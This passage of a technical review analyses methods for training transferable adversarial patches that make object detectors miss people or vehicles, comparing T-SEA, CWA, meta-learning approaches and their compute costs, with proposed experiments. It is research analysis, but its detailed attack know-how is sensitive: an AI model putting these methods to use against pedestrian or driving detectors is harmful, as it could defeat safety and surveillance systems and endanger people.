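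The gain in the YOLOv5 ablation can't be divided between tuning and the self-ensemble steps in the same way, because the baseline scores are also the ones listed for the original AdvPatch. If they belong to the tuned version, the self-ensemble steps account for the full 28.7 points. If they belong to the original, the tuned baseline is missing and tuning may account for some of the gain. If the baseline were instead the 40.1 that Chen and colleagues got with the tuned settings, the self-ensemble steps would account for about 20 points.

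The optimiser matters too. The next table shows held-out mAP for patches trained on YOLOv5 with five update rules. The last three were developed for perturbing single images, and MIM is the basic iterative method (BIM) with momentum.

| Update rule | AdvPatch | T-SEA | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 48.25 | 19.59 | 28.7 |
| SGD | 55.97 | 15.85 | 40.1 |
| MIM | 33.51 | 15.43 | 18.1 |
| BIM | 32.93 | 19.15 | 13.8 |
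| PGD | 38.70 | 18.06 | 20.6 |

Replacing Adam with BIM improved AdvPatch by 15 points, almost as much as cutout did in the ablation. T-SEA's scores varied much less across update rules, so the size of its advantage depends largely on how well the baseline was trained. It still beat AdvPatch by at least 13 points with every rule.

### Eight surrogates and an outside retest

Huang and colleagues trained T-SEA on each of eight detectors in turn, and it transferred better than AdvPatch every time. Its average across the held-out detectors ranged from 9.16 with YOLOv2 as the surrogate to 47.93 with YOLOv3-tiny. While developing P3A, Cao and colleagues retested T-SEA with the same eight detectors on the INRIA images and eight other datasets, seven of which show driving scenes.

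The table gives average mAP on the seven held-out detectors for six of the surrogates. The last column is calculated from the published scores for individual detectors.

| Surrogate | AdvPatch, original test | T-SEA, original test | T-SEA, retest on INRIA | T-SEA, retest on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 36.46 | 9.16 | 31.61 | 50.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | 26.75 | 10.91 | 66.64 | 56.5 |
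| SSD | 51.61 | 19.29 | 64.62 | 44.7 |
| YOLOv5 | 48.25 | 19.59 | 55.73 | 56.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 57.19 | 40.28 | 53.93 | 51.8 |
| YOLOv3-tiny | 61.83 | 47.93 | 59.60 | 51.2 |

In the original test, changing the surrogate shifted T-SEA's score by up to 39 points, a larger difference than T-SEA's gain over AdvPatch with any surrogate in the table. An ordinary AdvPatch trained on Faster R-CNN transferred better than T-SEA patches trained on YOLOv3 or YOLOv3-tiny.

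The retest on INRIA gave very different results, although both teams used each detector's clean predictions as the ground truth. T-SEA was weaker with all six surrogates, and Faster R-CNN dropped from second-best surrogate to last. Cao and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy. The detector weights, the patch size at test time or the confidence cut-off could have differed. Until someone resolves this, neither the 9.16 nor the ranking of surrogates can safely be used to predict results elsewhere.

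The retest supports T-SEA's lead over AdvPatch, unlike Zhu and colleagues' comparison. With YOLOv2 as the surrogate, held-out mAP on the eight other datasets averaged 83.7 with random noise, 78.5 with AdvPatch and 50.1 with T-SEA. But AdvPatch hardly worked even on YOLOv2 itself, where mAP was 76.33 compared with 81.74 for noise, so the retest probably exaggerates T-SEA's lead.

T-SEA's lead is much smaller on Cao and colleagues' stricter measure, the share of images in which at least one person has no overlapping box. Across the held-out detectors, this share averaged 20% with noise, 26% with AdvPatch and 35% with T-SEA. On Faster R-CNN, the share was 26% with T-SEA, compared with 32% with AdvPatch and 23% with noise, even though T-SEA reduced mAP to 21 points below the AdvPatch result. Much of T-SEA's effect on that detector evidently came from broken or misplaced boxes rather than missed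 people.

T-SEA patches trained on these older convolutional detectors also had some effect on newer ones. Averaged over the eight surrogates, mAP was 58.3 on the transformer RT-DETRv2, 66.5 on YOLOv8 and 56.8 on YOLO11. Cao and colleagues report no control patch for these three detectors, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from the patch covering the person.

### Replacing ShakeDrop in transformers

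Using a transformer as the surrogate is harder. Huang and colleagues write that augmentation and cutout work with transformer detectors but that ShakeDrop doesn't apply directly, and they left a replacement to future work. They don't explain why it doesn't apply. A transformer layer also adds corrections to its input, so the same formula could be written for it. A transformer splits an image into small pieces, called tokens, and its attention blocks control how much each token draws on the others. The more likely problem is that rescaling would weaken an attention block's output and cut off much of that exchange.

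Experiments on image classifiers support this explanation. In *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement*, Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that switching off a few attention blocks at random improved transfer, but switching off too many could harm it. Ordinary attention dropout brought only a small gain, which they attribute to lost information.

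Their alternative keeps the blocks and changes the attention weights. If *A* is the table of weights, with each row adding up to 1, the altered table is

$$A'=\operatorname{softmax}(A\odot M)$$

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries, each entry of *M* is a random number between 1 − *d* and 1 + *d*, and softmax makes each row add up to 1 again. Ren and colleagues set *d* to 25 or 30, so the factors are large and often negative. Suppose a token gives three others weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random factors are 10, −5 and 20. The products are 7, −1 and 2, and the new weights are about 0.993, 0.000 and 0.007. If attention is spread evenly over 200 tokens, each weight is only 0.005, and the new weights stay almost even.

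The change therefore mostly affects concentrated attention, pushing its weights towards 0 or 1. Near those extremes, softmax's output barely changes with its inputs, so less of the gradient flows through the attention weights. Ren and colleagues argue that this part of the gradient accounts for much of the overfitting to the surrogate. They apply the change to only some layers, five in the classifier ViT-B.

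They combine the random attention factors with a running average of each block's output over successive training steps. Together, the two techniques beat the best earlier method of this kind by up to 7.0% on average across 13 classifiers. The tests used faint perturbations of whole images. The running average would need changes for a universal patch because it assumes that the same image returns at every step. Patch training moves on to new photographs, so the average would mix their features. The random attention factors don't have this limitation.

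*Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025) varies a transformer by randomly dropping individual attention weights and shuffling the attention heads, the parallel sets of weights within a layer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes SETR, which attaches a shared classifier after every block so that one transformer acts as an ensemble of networks of different depths. SETR would need a redesign for detectors, which output boxes as well as classes.

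The faint image perturbations in *When Robots Obey the Patch* require no change to the surrogate's architecture and could in principle work with any differentiable detector. They imitate the effect of using an adversarially trained surrogate without retraining the model.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these replacements on universal patches trained against transformer detectors, and reducing overfitting might not be enough. Bayer and colleagues found that patches from several other model families degraded RT-DETR's performance more than patches trained on RT-DETR itself. An overfitted patch should be unusually strong on its own surrogate, so the main problem with RT-DETR may be that training fails to find a strong patch.

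## Meta-learned starting points and updates

Averaging the loss over several surrogate models, or over random variants of one, uses every model to optimize the patch and leaves none for testing it. Meta-learning divides the same models and images into tasks, optimizing the patch on one part of this material and testing it on another during training.

Attackers use meta-learning in two ways, which require different access to the target model. A meta-learned starting patch needs a few steps of fine-tuning on each new model, so the attacker must have that model's gradients. A meta-learned update produces a finished patch that should transfer without adaptation. Most experiments of either kind test faint changes to whole images, so there is little direct evidence about patches.

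### How MAML and Reptile work

Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) in 2017. Each task has a support set of images for adapting and a query set for checking the result. For *K* tasks and a single adaptation step of size α, MAML looks for the starting patch *p* that solves

$$\min_p\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k^{\text{query}}\big(p-\alpha\nabla L_k^{\text{support}}(p)\big)$$

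The program computes the loss on the adapted patch but uses it to update the starting patch. It therefore has to differentiate through the adaptation step, which requires second derivatives.

Reptile, from 2018, avoids them. It takes several ordinary steps on each task, ending at an adapted patch *p*′<sub>k</sub>, and then moves the start part of the way towards the average of these patches:

$$p\leftarrow(1-\sigma)\,p+\frac{\sigma}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p'_k$$

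Suppose the patch has one pixel and there are two surrogates, with losses *L*<sub>A</sub> = 4(*p* − 0.2)² and *L*<sub>B</sub> = (*p* − 0.8)². The pixel starts at 0.5, and the adaptation step size α is 0.1. One step takes the pixel to 0.26 on A and 0.56 on B, where the slopes are 0.48 and −0.48. MAML multiplies each slope by the fraction of a small change in the start that remains after the adaptation step. That fraction is 0.2 for A, whose loss curves more sharply, and 0.8 for B. The products, 0.096 and −0.384, average −0.144, so an update with a step size of 0.5 raises the start to 0.572.

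Reptile with five steps per task reaches 0.200 on A and 0.702 on B, for an average of 0.451. With σ = 0.25, the starting point moves to 0.488. The table shows where repeated updates of each kind settle.

| Method | Final starting value | Mean loss, no adaptation | Mean loss after one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging the losses | 0.32 | 0.144 | 0.075 |
| Reptile, five steps | 0.44 | 0.181 | 0.046 |
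| MAML, one step | 0.68 | 0.468 | 0.023 |

MAML's starting value is near B's optimum because one step is enough to correct the pixel for A. Of the three values, it is the best to start from but the worst to use without adaptation. A starting patch that adapts quickly may therefore transfer badly, so a test has to measure adaptation speed and transfer separately.

### Starting patterns that adapt in a few steps

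Yuan, Chen and Yu (2021), in *Meta Adversarial Perturbations*, applied the MAML idea to faint perturbations of whole images, which could change no pixel value by more than 8 out of 255. They trained each starting perturbation on 100 small photographs from CIFAR-10, so that one gradient step on a new image would make the classifier fail. In each round of training, they adapted the perturbation to one batch of images, computed the loss on a second batch and used that loss to update the starting perturbation.

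The adaptation step uses only the signs of the gradient, and tiny changes in the starting point almost never flip a sign. The second-derivative term in MAML is therefore zero, although the paper describes it as a computational burden.

The next table averages accuracy on test images over seven classifiers, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 94.6% |
| Ordinary universal perturbation, no adaptation | 50.8% |
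| One step from the clean image | 37.5% |
| One step from a start learned on the same classifier | 21.5% |
| One step from a start learned on a different classifier | 22.5% |

A starting point learned on another architecture was only one point worse than one learned on the target model. But the attack then took a gradient step on the target for every image, so the last row doesn't measure transfer to a model the attacker can't access.

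The experiment also lacks the controls needed to measure what meta-learning added. Chia-Hung Yuan and colleagues didn't test their starting perturbation without the step, or apply the step to a random start or to the ordinary universal perturbation. The ordinary perturbation alone cut accuracy almost in half, so one step might have brought it close to the meta-learned result.

*Meta-Attack* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2021) extends the idea to printed images and new models. An earlier method learned how printing and photography change a picture, but it needed a very large collection of digital images paired with photographs of their printouts. *Meta-Attack* treats the problem as learning from a few examples. It trains a generator, a network that outputs adversarial images, and simulates distortions of colour and shape during training.

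Each task combines a support set, a query set and a target classifier. The generator trains on the support images and is tested on the query images. Training over many such tasks should prepare it for unfamiliar classes and classifiers. It then adapts to a new case using a few digital and photographed images.

*A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) lists Meta-Attack as a white-box method that alters the whole picture rather than adding a patch. It reports a success rate of 95.2% on photographed images. That figure combines results from whatever models the test covered, so it doesn't specifically measure success on unseen models. If the generator had first trained on a new classifier, a high success rate on that classifier would show fast adaptation rather than transfer.

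*Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) uses Reptile to learn a starting perturbation for attacks on models that process both images and text. Each task has its own target image, and the perturbation should make the model mistake the attacked images for it. For a new target, the method adapts the starting perturbation on fewer than 20 source images. This could save training time when the target changes, but the tasks don't train the starting perturbation to handle differences between models.

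### Simulating an unseen model

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, in *Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack* (2021), aim for a perturbation that needs no further adaptation. In each of 40 rounds, their method, MGAA, picks six classifiers at random from a pool of ten and attacks five of them together for several steps by averaging their logits. It then takes one step against the sixth, which stands in for an unknown model, and keeps only that step.

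Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, and five steps against the group raise it to 105. At that point the sixth classifier's gradient also points towards a brighter pixel, so the program takes a step of 0.4. It adds this step to the original 100 and begins the next round at 100.4. The group's steps affect the image only by changing where the program measures the sixth classifier's gradient.

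With one small step of size α against the group, a first-order approximation gives

$$J_6(x+\alpha g_{1\text{–}5})\approx J_6(x)+\alpha\,g_{1\text{–}5}^{\top}g_6$$

where *J*<sub>6</sub> is the loss the attack tries to raise on the sixth classifier, and the *g* terms are the gradients of the group and of the sixth. The second term favours images on which the gradients agree, much as CWA's Reptile-style steps do. Zheng Yuan and colleagues describe it as a cosine similarity, but it is a dot product, so longer gradients raise it too.

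"Meta Gradient Adversarial Attack" tests MGAA on 1,000 ImageNet images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The attack computes a new perturbation for each image, covering the whole image. The table gives targeted success rates with five steps against the ensemble, averaged over the ten surrogates and five held-out models.

| Base attack | Surrogates | Surrogates, with MGAA | Held-out | Held-out, with MGAA |
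|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 75.8% | 96.3% | 2.8% | 8.6% |
| Input diversity | 67.4% | 95.1% | 19.4% | 47.9% |
| Input diversity and blurred gradient | 42.9% | 85.5% | 23.9% | 38.2% |

(In the last row, the paper's averages agree with its scores for individual models only if two of those scores have been swapped.)

With input diversity, MGAA more than doubled success on held-out models. Success on the surrogates also rose, by 21 to 43 points, so the ordinary ensemble attacks had been well below the success rate they could have reached on their own surrogates. Some of the gain on held-out models therefore probably comes from better optimisation rather than from simulating an unseen model.

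The simulation was also fairly easy. Six of the ten classifiers in the pool are versions of Inception or Inception-ResNet, so whenever one of these was the sixth model, the group of five had to include another. If the two ResNets also count as relatives, the sixth model had a relative in the group in about 71% of rounds. Some held-out models also had relatives in the pool, including a wider MobileNet than the one in the pool and an adversarially trained Inception v3. These results therefore provide little evidence about transfer between families as different as YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

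The untargeted results, where any wrong label counts as a success, can be compared roughly at equal compute. An ordinary attack on ten surrogates for 40 steps takes 400 passes per picture. MGAA takes 40 × (5*s* + 1) passes, where *s* is the number of steps against the group. Both attacks in the next table use input diversity and a blurred gradient, and the averages are over six held-out models.

| Attack | Passes per picture | Held-out success |
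|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 400 | 92.1% |
| MGAA, one group step | 240 | 92.0% |
| MGAA, two group steps | 440 | 93.2% |
| MGAA, five group steps | 1,040 | 94.3% |
| MGAA, eight group steps | 1,640 | 94.7% |

With about equal compute, MGAA raised the success rate by one point. The success rates leave little room for improvement, so the gain might be larger in the targeted setting. With 10 rounds instead of 40, MGAA took about as long as the ordinary attack, and Zheng Yuan and colleagues report that it still succeeded more often on both surrogate and held-out models.

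*Learning to Learn Transferable Generative Attack for Person Re-Identification* (2024) trains a generator to fool systems that match pictures of the same person across cameras. It makes the simulation harder by changing the dataset as well as the model between the training and testing parts of each task. Changing the dataset could also help a patch method, since most public detectors share COCO as training data.

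### Making tasks from one surrogate

MGAA needs a pool of models, but *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) builds its tasks from a single surrogate model. Its method, LLTA, also makes faint changes to whole images, one at a time. Each task pairs a randomly resized and padded copy of the image with a modified version of the surrogate.

LLTA changes only the gradient of a residual block, whereas T-SEA's ShakeDrop changes the block's output. If the block's input is 2.0 and its correction is 0.6, the output stays at 2.6, but the gradient that passes through the correction is multiplied by a decay factor, such as 0.5. The classifier's predictions stay the same, while the attack relies more on the direct path around the block. LLTA first tunes a separate factor for each block to reduce the overall gradient, which should make the model behave more linearly, and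 then varies the factors at random.

At each of ten attack steps, LLTA creates 20 support tasks and 10 query tasks. It repeats the following procedure five times:

1. Average the gradients over a random selection of the support tasks.
2. Use the signs of that average to make a temporary perturbation of the maximum allowed size.
3. Add the temporary perturbation to the query images and average the gradients there.

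LLTA then moves the real perturbation one small step along the sum of the support and query gradients, whereas MGAA discards the gradients it computes on its first group.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with two surrogate models. The targets were 11 other ordinary classifiers and four adversarially trained networks. The table shows transfer success when they removed one part at a time.

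| Version | ResNet-50 to ordinary | ResNet-50 to hardened | DenseNet-121 to ordinary | DenseNet-121 to hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full LLTA | 86.7% | 46.2% | 86.5% | 57.3% |
| Without resizing and padding | 84.3% | 42.3% | 86.1% | 53.1% |
| Without changes to the surrogate | 58.0% | 28.5% | 63.8% | 34.6% |
| Without meta-learning | 74.4% | 28.6% | 76.0% | 37.9% |

Removing meta-learning from LLTA lowered its attack success rate by 10 to 12 points on ordinary targets and 18 to 19 on hardened ones. This is the clearest published sign that the meta-learning step adds something, because the surrogate stays the same. But Fang and colleagues don't say what replaced it. Full LLTA computes at least 50 query gradients at every step, and if the reduced version simply computed fewer, part of the drop comes from averaging over fewer random variants. A fair control would average the same number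 of gradients without the temporary perturbation. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes longer but don't report by how much.

LLTA's lead over other attacks also depends on the models tested and on whether the attacks use momentum. The paper's headline gain of 12.85 points is for DenseNet-121 against hardened targets. Against ordinary targets, LLTA beat the best competing method by 7.3 points with ResNet-50 and 6.0 with DenseNet-121. When Fang and colleagues added momentum to every method, the leads shrank to 3.7 and 2.8 points.

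### Starting patches for adversarial training

The main experiment with actual patches tests a defense. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches*, Metzen, Finnie and Hutmacher (2021) train models on images with strong universal patches. The strongest patch changes whenever the model's weights change, and retraining a patch from scratch at every step would take far too much computation. Meta adversarial training (MAT) instead keeps a collection of starting patches and updates them alongside the model.

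For a classifier of small ImageNet pictures with 200 classes, the collection holds 1,000 patches. Each begins as a shrunken training picture and has its own target class and step size, so that the patches don't all exploit the same weakness. For each training image, the program does the following:

1. It picks five patches at random and keeps the one that gives the highest loss.
2. It improves that patch with five gradient steps against the current model.
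3. It updates the model's weights on the image with the improved patch.
4. It moves the stored patch a quarter of the way towards the improved one, as in Reptile.

If a stored pixel is 0.40 and the improved patch has 0.60 there, the new stored value is 0.45. Training took about two days on one GPU, only an hour longer than standard adversarial training with the same number of gradient steps. Ordinary training took 11 hours.

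Metzen and colleagues tested each finished model by training new patches against it for 2,500 steps. The patches covered about 14% of the picture. The table shows each model's accuracy, averaged over five runs, so higher numbers mean a better defence.

| Training method | Clean | Attack from random start | Attack from picture start | Worst of four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55% | 3% | 3% | 2% |
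| New patch each time | 57% | 6% | 7% | 6% |
| One patch, updated with the model | 49% | 41% | 9% | 9% |
| MAT, random starting patches | 58% | 56% | 32% | 23% |
| Full MAT | 59% | 56% | 55% | 53% |

Full MAT kept accuracy at 53% or more under every attack and was slightly more accurate on clean pictures than ordinary training. The meta-learning update accounts for only part of this. When Metzen and colleagues replaced each stored patch with its improved version, instead of moving it a quarter of the way there, worst-case accuracy fell from 53% to 50%. Using one gradient step instead of five lowered it to 45%, and starting the stored patches from random noise lowered it to 23%.

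They also trained a YOLOv3 traffic-light detector with a collection of ten patches, each covering less than half a percent of the image. The clean mAP was 41 with each training method. Under attack, it was 9 with ordinary training, 26 with a single patch updated alongside the model, and 38 with MAT when the patches began as pieces of training images. The attacks worked largely by making the detector report lights that weren't there.

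None of these scores measures transfer between models, because each new patch is trained directly on the model it attacks. The paper's "transfer attack" reuses patches from earlier stages of the same model's training, so the weights differ but the architecture and training data stay the same. Metzen and colleagues also left MAT's stored patches out of the evaluation to avoid biasing it, and did not test whether those patches transfer to other networks.

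*Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors* (2026) tested patches from repeated rounds of attack and hardening on 21 ordinary YOLO detectors. Patches from later rounds tended to be stronger on these detectors under one training schedule but weaker under another. This decline may have happened because the hardened surrogates no longer resembled the ordinary targets. These results don't suggest that updating a patch as its surrogate is adversarially trained reliably makes the patch transfer.

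### Comparing starting patches on held-out detectors

As of 2026, nobody appears to have compared meta-learned and random starting patches on held-out detectors. The closest evidence comes from *Suppress with a Patch* (2022), which compared black, white, grey and two kinds of random noise as starts for a universal patch against an object detector. None led to a clearly higher success rate, although noise from a normal distribution converged faster. A meta-learned start might therefore save time on an ordinary detector without making the final patch stronger.

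Hardened models may be different. In Metzen and colleagues' experiment, the classifier trained with a single changing patch kept 41% accuracy when the attack started from noise but only 9% when it started from a picture. The attack evidently had trouble reaching some strong patches from noise, and a learned start could matter most when that happens.

A direct test would be to train a starting patch on several detectors, then fine-tune it on a detector from a family excluded from the meta-learning. The results could be compared with fine-tuning from random noise, a grey square and an ordinary ensemble patch. The ensemble patch is the most important comparison because it takes less computation to make and already contains information from several models. Scores before fine-tuning would measure transfer, while scores after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 steps would show whether a learned start has a lasting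 advantage or only speeds up early progress. Ten runs per start, as in the experiments by Bayer and colleagues, would show whether the differences exceed chance.

The choice of detector families for training and testing could decide the result. In the *AdvSerial* benchmark, Huang and colleagues found that patches trained on YOLO models succeeded in 3.81% to 29.90% of cases on Faster R-CNN and in 16.19% to 61.90% on the transformer D-DETR. Patches trained on D-DETR succeeded on YOLO models in about 74% of cases. A starting point learned on YOLO models would transfer much more easily to another YOLO model than to Faster R-CNN, so evaluations should hold out each family in turn.

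Testing a meta-learned update requires a different comparison, without fine-tuning. A patch version of MGAA would attack several detectors on one batch of photographs, then attack a detector from another family on a second batch and keep only the update from that last step. Plain averaging and CWA would train on the same detectors, with the same number of passes. The comparison should also include a version that takes its last step against one of the first detectors. If that version transfers equally well, the benefit comes from the extra steps rather than from simulating an unseen model.

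## The price in compute and in patch strength

Techniques that improve transfer usually need more compute per patch update. They can also weaken the patch against the surrogate it was trained on, and a larger patch can hide that loss. A fair comparison therefore includes the number of passes, the white-box score and the patch area alongside the held-out score.

### Passes per update

Training an ordinary patch on one surrogate takes one pass per update, and averaging over *K* surrogates takes *K*. CWA takes 2*K* because it first needs *K* passes to compute the average gradient for its uphill step, then another *K* to take a step on each surrogate in turn.

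Random transformations add no passes if each update uses one random version of each photograph. Averaging over *S* versions of every photograph multiplies the number of passes by *S*. Chen and colleagues timed both kinds of attack on image classifiers, using six surrogates. Ten steps of a momentum attack took 10 passes per surrogate and 0.8 seconds, and adding random resizing changed neither figure. SSA, which randomly alters the image's frequencies and averages the results, took 200 passes per surrogate and 18.5 seconds.

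T-SEA uses only one surrogate, but it begins each update with an extra forward pass on the clean images to find the people. With frozen weights, a forward pass takes roughly as much compute as a backward pass, so each update takes about 1.5 times the compute of one forward and one backward pass. Storing the boxes would avoid the extra pass, provided the program moved them whenever it cropped or rotated the image.

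For meta-learning, the number of passes per update depends on the inner and outer steps. Reptile takes *s* inner steps on each of *K* tasks and then moves the starting patch by simple arithmetic, so an update takes *Ks* passes. MAML adds one pass per task on the query images, for a total of *K*(*s* + 1), and differentiating through the inner steps takes extra compute. A patch version of MGAA that attacked *K* − 1 surrogates for *s* steps and then took one step against the last would need (*K* − 1)*s* + 1 passes.

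More passes don't guarantee better transfer. In Chen and colleagues' tests, RAP, another attack that looks for a flat region of the loss, used 3,400 passes per surrogate. When they limited changes to 4 out of 255 per pixel, RAP's average success on 16 ordinary classifiers was 44.4%. The momentum attack reached 52.4% with 10 passes per surrogate, and CWA reached 59.1% with 20.

A large surrogate also takes more compute per pass than a small one. Bayer and colleagues trained every patch for 100 epochs, so the larger detectors, which usually gave better transfer, used more compute but not more updates. Longer training therefore can't explain their advantage.

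### Memory and parallel passes

A forward computation produces intermediate results, called activations, which the GPU has to keep until the backward computation has used them. Suppose each of four surrogates needs 0.2 GB for its weights and 4 GB for its activations. A program that averages losses can process one surrogate at a time, add its gradient to a running total and discard the activations. It then needs 4 × 0.2 + 4 = 4.8 GB. Averaging logits would take 16.8 GB, because no backward computation can start until all four classifiers have produced their logits. (Recomputing the activations would save memory but take longer.)

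MAML needs even more memory per surrogate. To differentiate through five inner steps, it must store the activations from all five and from the query pass, which takes at least 24 GB for one surrogate in this example. Chen and colleagues designed CWA's sequential steps to avoid second derivatives because computing them takes a lot of time and memory.

Averaging also runs faster on several GPUs. Every surrogate starts from the same patch, so four GPUs can run the four passes at once, and the update takes as long as the slowest pass. CWA can't compute the second surrogate's gradient until it has taken the first surrogate's step. With four surrogates, it needs one round of parallel passes and then four more in a row, so an update takes about five times as long as averaging, even though it uses only twice as many passes. Splitting each batch of photographs between the GPUs would recover some of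 that time.

In Chen and colleagues' timings, the order of the passes made little difference. The sequential steps alone took 1.0 seconds, compared with 0.8 for the momentum attack and 1.8 for full CWA.

### A fixed budget of 77,000 passes

Huang and colleagues train on 614 photographs in batches of eight, which gives 77 updates per epoch and 77,000 over their 1,000 epochs. The table shows how many updates each technique could make in 77,000 passes, assuming four surrogates for the ensemble and meta-learning methods and five inner steps for meta-learning. The third column gives the number of passes that must run one after another, however many GPUs are available.

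| Technique | Passes per update | Passes in sequence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One surrogate | 1 | 1 | 77,000 |
| T-SEA | 1.5 | 1.5 | 51,333 |
| Average of four surrogates | 4 | 1 | 19,250 |
| One surrogate, five versions of each photograph | 5 | 1 | 15,400 |
| CWA | 8 | 5 | 9,625 |
| Patch version of MGAA | 16 | 6 | 4,812 |
| Reptile | 20 | 5 | 3,850 |

With this budget, CWA could train for 125 epochs and the ordinary patch for 1,000. If every method instead trains for 1,000 epochs, the ordinary patch uses 77,000 passes, the four-surrogate average uses 308,000 and CWA uses 616,000. This favours the methods that use more compute if the ordinary patch is still improving when training stops, because with the same compute it could have trained for thousands more epochs.

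Equal passes can instead be unfair to CWA, since 125 epochs may be too few for it. A better test would be to save each patch at intervals and plot its held-out score against the passes used so far. Once the ordinary patch's curve has flattened, extra compute can no longer explain the gap between the patches, although a poor learning-rate schedule still might.

Chen and colleagues tested how compute affects attacks on classifiers by varying the number of attack steps and averaging the success rate over 31 models. CWA did better than the other attacks at every number of steps, and even its five-step version stayed ahead. Five steps of CWA use as many passes as ten steps of the momentum attack, so extra passes don't explain CWA's advantage over that attack.

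Detector patches could behave differently. The classifier attack stops after about ten steps on a single image, which favours methods that improve quickly at first. Patch training can run for tens of thousands of updates, so a slower method has time to catch up. Chen and colleagues took many of their patch settings from Huang and colleagues. If those included the 1,000 epochs, averaging over the two surrogates used 154,000 passes and CWA used 308,000. Training the averaged patch for another 1,000 epochs would show how much of CWA's 25-point lead remains.

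Extra compute sometimes helps very little. Going from two surrogates to three takes 50% more passes, but it improved AdvAD's average mAP by only 0.7 points in tests by Zhu and colleagues.

### Published training times

Few patch papers report training times, and those that do mostly aim to make many patches quickly. *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025) aims to produce a varied set of patches for adversarial training. The paper's ordinary method trains one patch against a large YOLOv5 model, using 23,453 COCO images. IPG instead trains on a small random sample for 200 epochs, then resets the learning rate and continues with a new sample, producing a patch from each.

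*AdvDenoise* (Li, Wang and Li, 2024) attacks vehicle detectors in a driving simulator. It first makes one working patch, then adds noise to it and removes the noise, guided by the detector's gradient, to produce a family of related patches.

The table also includes the time to train an ordinary YOLOv10 patch for 150 epochs, from *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*. The success rates come from different tests, so they are comparable only within each paper.

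| Method | GPUs | Patches | Total hours | Hours per patch | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary YOLOv10 patch | RTX 4090 | 1 | about 3.5 | 3.5 | – |
| Ordinary method in *IPG* | RTX 4090 | 1 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 66.9% |
| IPG | RTX 4090 | 25 | 112.6 | 4.5 | 60.0% |
| AdvPatch in *AdvDenoise* | four RTX 3090s | 100 | 348 | 3.5 | 56.8% |
| AdvDenoise | four RTX 3090s | 100 | 210 | 2.1 | 82.5% |

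The two ordinary methods trained on an RTX 4090 differ 14-fold in training time. The slower one used about 38 times as many images and a different detector, so the training times are weak evidence of which method is more efficient.

IPG made patches 11 times faster, but lowered white-box success by 7 points. It builds each patch from the previous one, and Lee and colleagues report only the average success of all 25. The first patch, finished after about four and a half hours, may have been weaker than the average.

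AdvDenoise took 40% less time than AdvPatch to make 100 patches and had a much higher success rate. Its first patch took slightly longer, 3.7 hours against 3.5, because the method saves time only once it has a patch to vary. AdvPatch updates its pixels over many steps, so Li and colleagues are wrong to suggest that it was faster because it needs no iterative optimisation. Patches made with convolutional surrogates transferred less well to the transformer detector CFDT, where their average success rate was 31.85% lower.

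The time saving in *TransPatch* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2022) was similar to IPG's saving per patch. Instead of adjusting pixels directly, the method trains a transformer network to generate the patch, with a new loss meant to make training more stable. In tests on two pedestrian datasets and one of stop signs, with the detectors YOLOv4, DETR and SSD, attack success rose by 20 to 30 percentage points with 10% of the training time. This suggests that the older methods had stopped well short of the best patch. The results cover the generator and the new loss together, so they don't measure the benefit of the generator alone, nor do they measure transfer to held-out detectors.

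A meta-learned starting patch, like AdvDenoise's first patch, saves compute only if it is reused enough times. Suppose learning the starting patch takes 77,000 passes and cuts the training of each new patch from 20,000 passes to 5,000. Each new patch then saves 15,000 passes, so the total savings exceed the initial 77,000 passes at the sixth patch. Training only one patch this way would take 82,000 passes, more than four times as many as starting from noise.

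Hardened surrogates also require compute before the attack begins, because they have to be trained. *PBCAT* lists 34 hours for ordinary adversarial training of Faster R-CNN, 26 for FCOS and 32 for DN-DETR, and slightly longer for its own method. These times don't include training the hardened backbone that each detector starts from. An attacker can skip all of this training by downloading a hardened detector, but otherwise may use far more compute on the surrogate than on the patch.

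### The price on the original surrogate

Training a patch for transfer can weaken it on its original surrogate, compared with a patch of equal area. In Chen and colleagues' tests, adding YOLOv3 as a second surrogate raised YOLOv5's mAP from 8 to 19, which means the patch was 11 points weaker. In the T-SEA ablation, image augmentation alone weakened the patch by 5 points. Other techniques seem to avoid this loss, since cutout, the full T-SEA method and CWA all improved both white-box strength and transfer.

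A perfectly optimised baseline patch would have the lowest possible loss on the training images. If a technique improves results on the surrogate, then either it reduced overfitting to those images or the baseline was not fully optimised.

A technique's measured effect on patch strength can depend on the update rule used to train the baseline. When Huang and colleagues trained and tested AdvPatch on YOLOv5, mAP was 20.39 with SGD, 13.39 with Adam and 8.47 with BIM. If a new technique left YOLOv5 with an mAP of 11, it would seem to improve white-box strength by 2.4 points compared with the Adam patch, but reduce it by 2.5 points compared with the BIM patch.

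T-SEA kept mAP below 2 with every update rule, so even the BIM patch left room for improvement, at least on the test photographs. But mAP this close to zero can hardly fall further, so a real difference in white-box strength may show up only in the loss.

Fine-tuning the finished CWA patch on YOLOv5 alone could show whether CWA gives up white-box strength to gain transfer. An experimenter would measure mAP on YOLOv5 and on the held-out detectors throughout the training. If mAP fell from 2 to 1 on YOLOv5 while the held-out average rose from 12 to 30, the patch would have gained one point of white-box strength and lost 18 points of transfer. If mAP fell on both, CWA hadn't yet reached the point where the two goals conflict.

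### How patch area can replace better training

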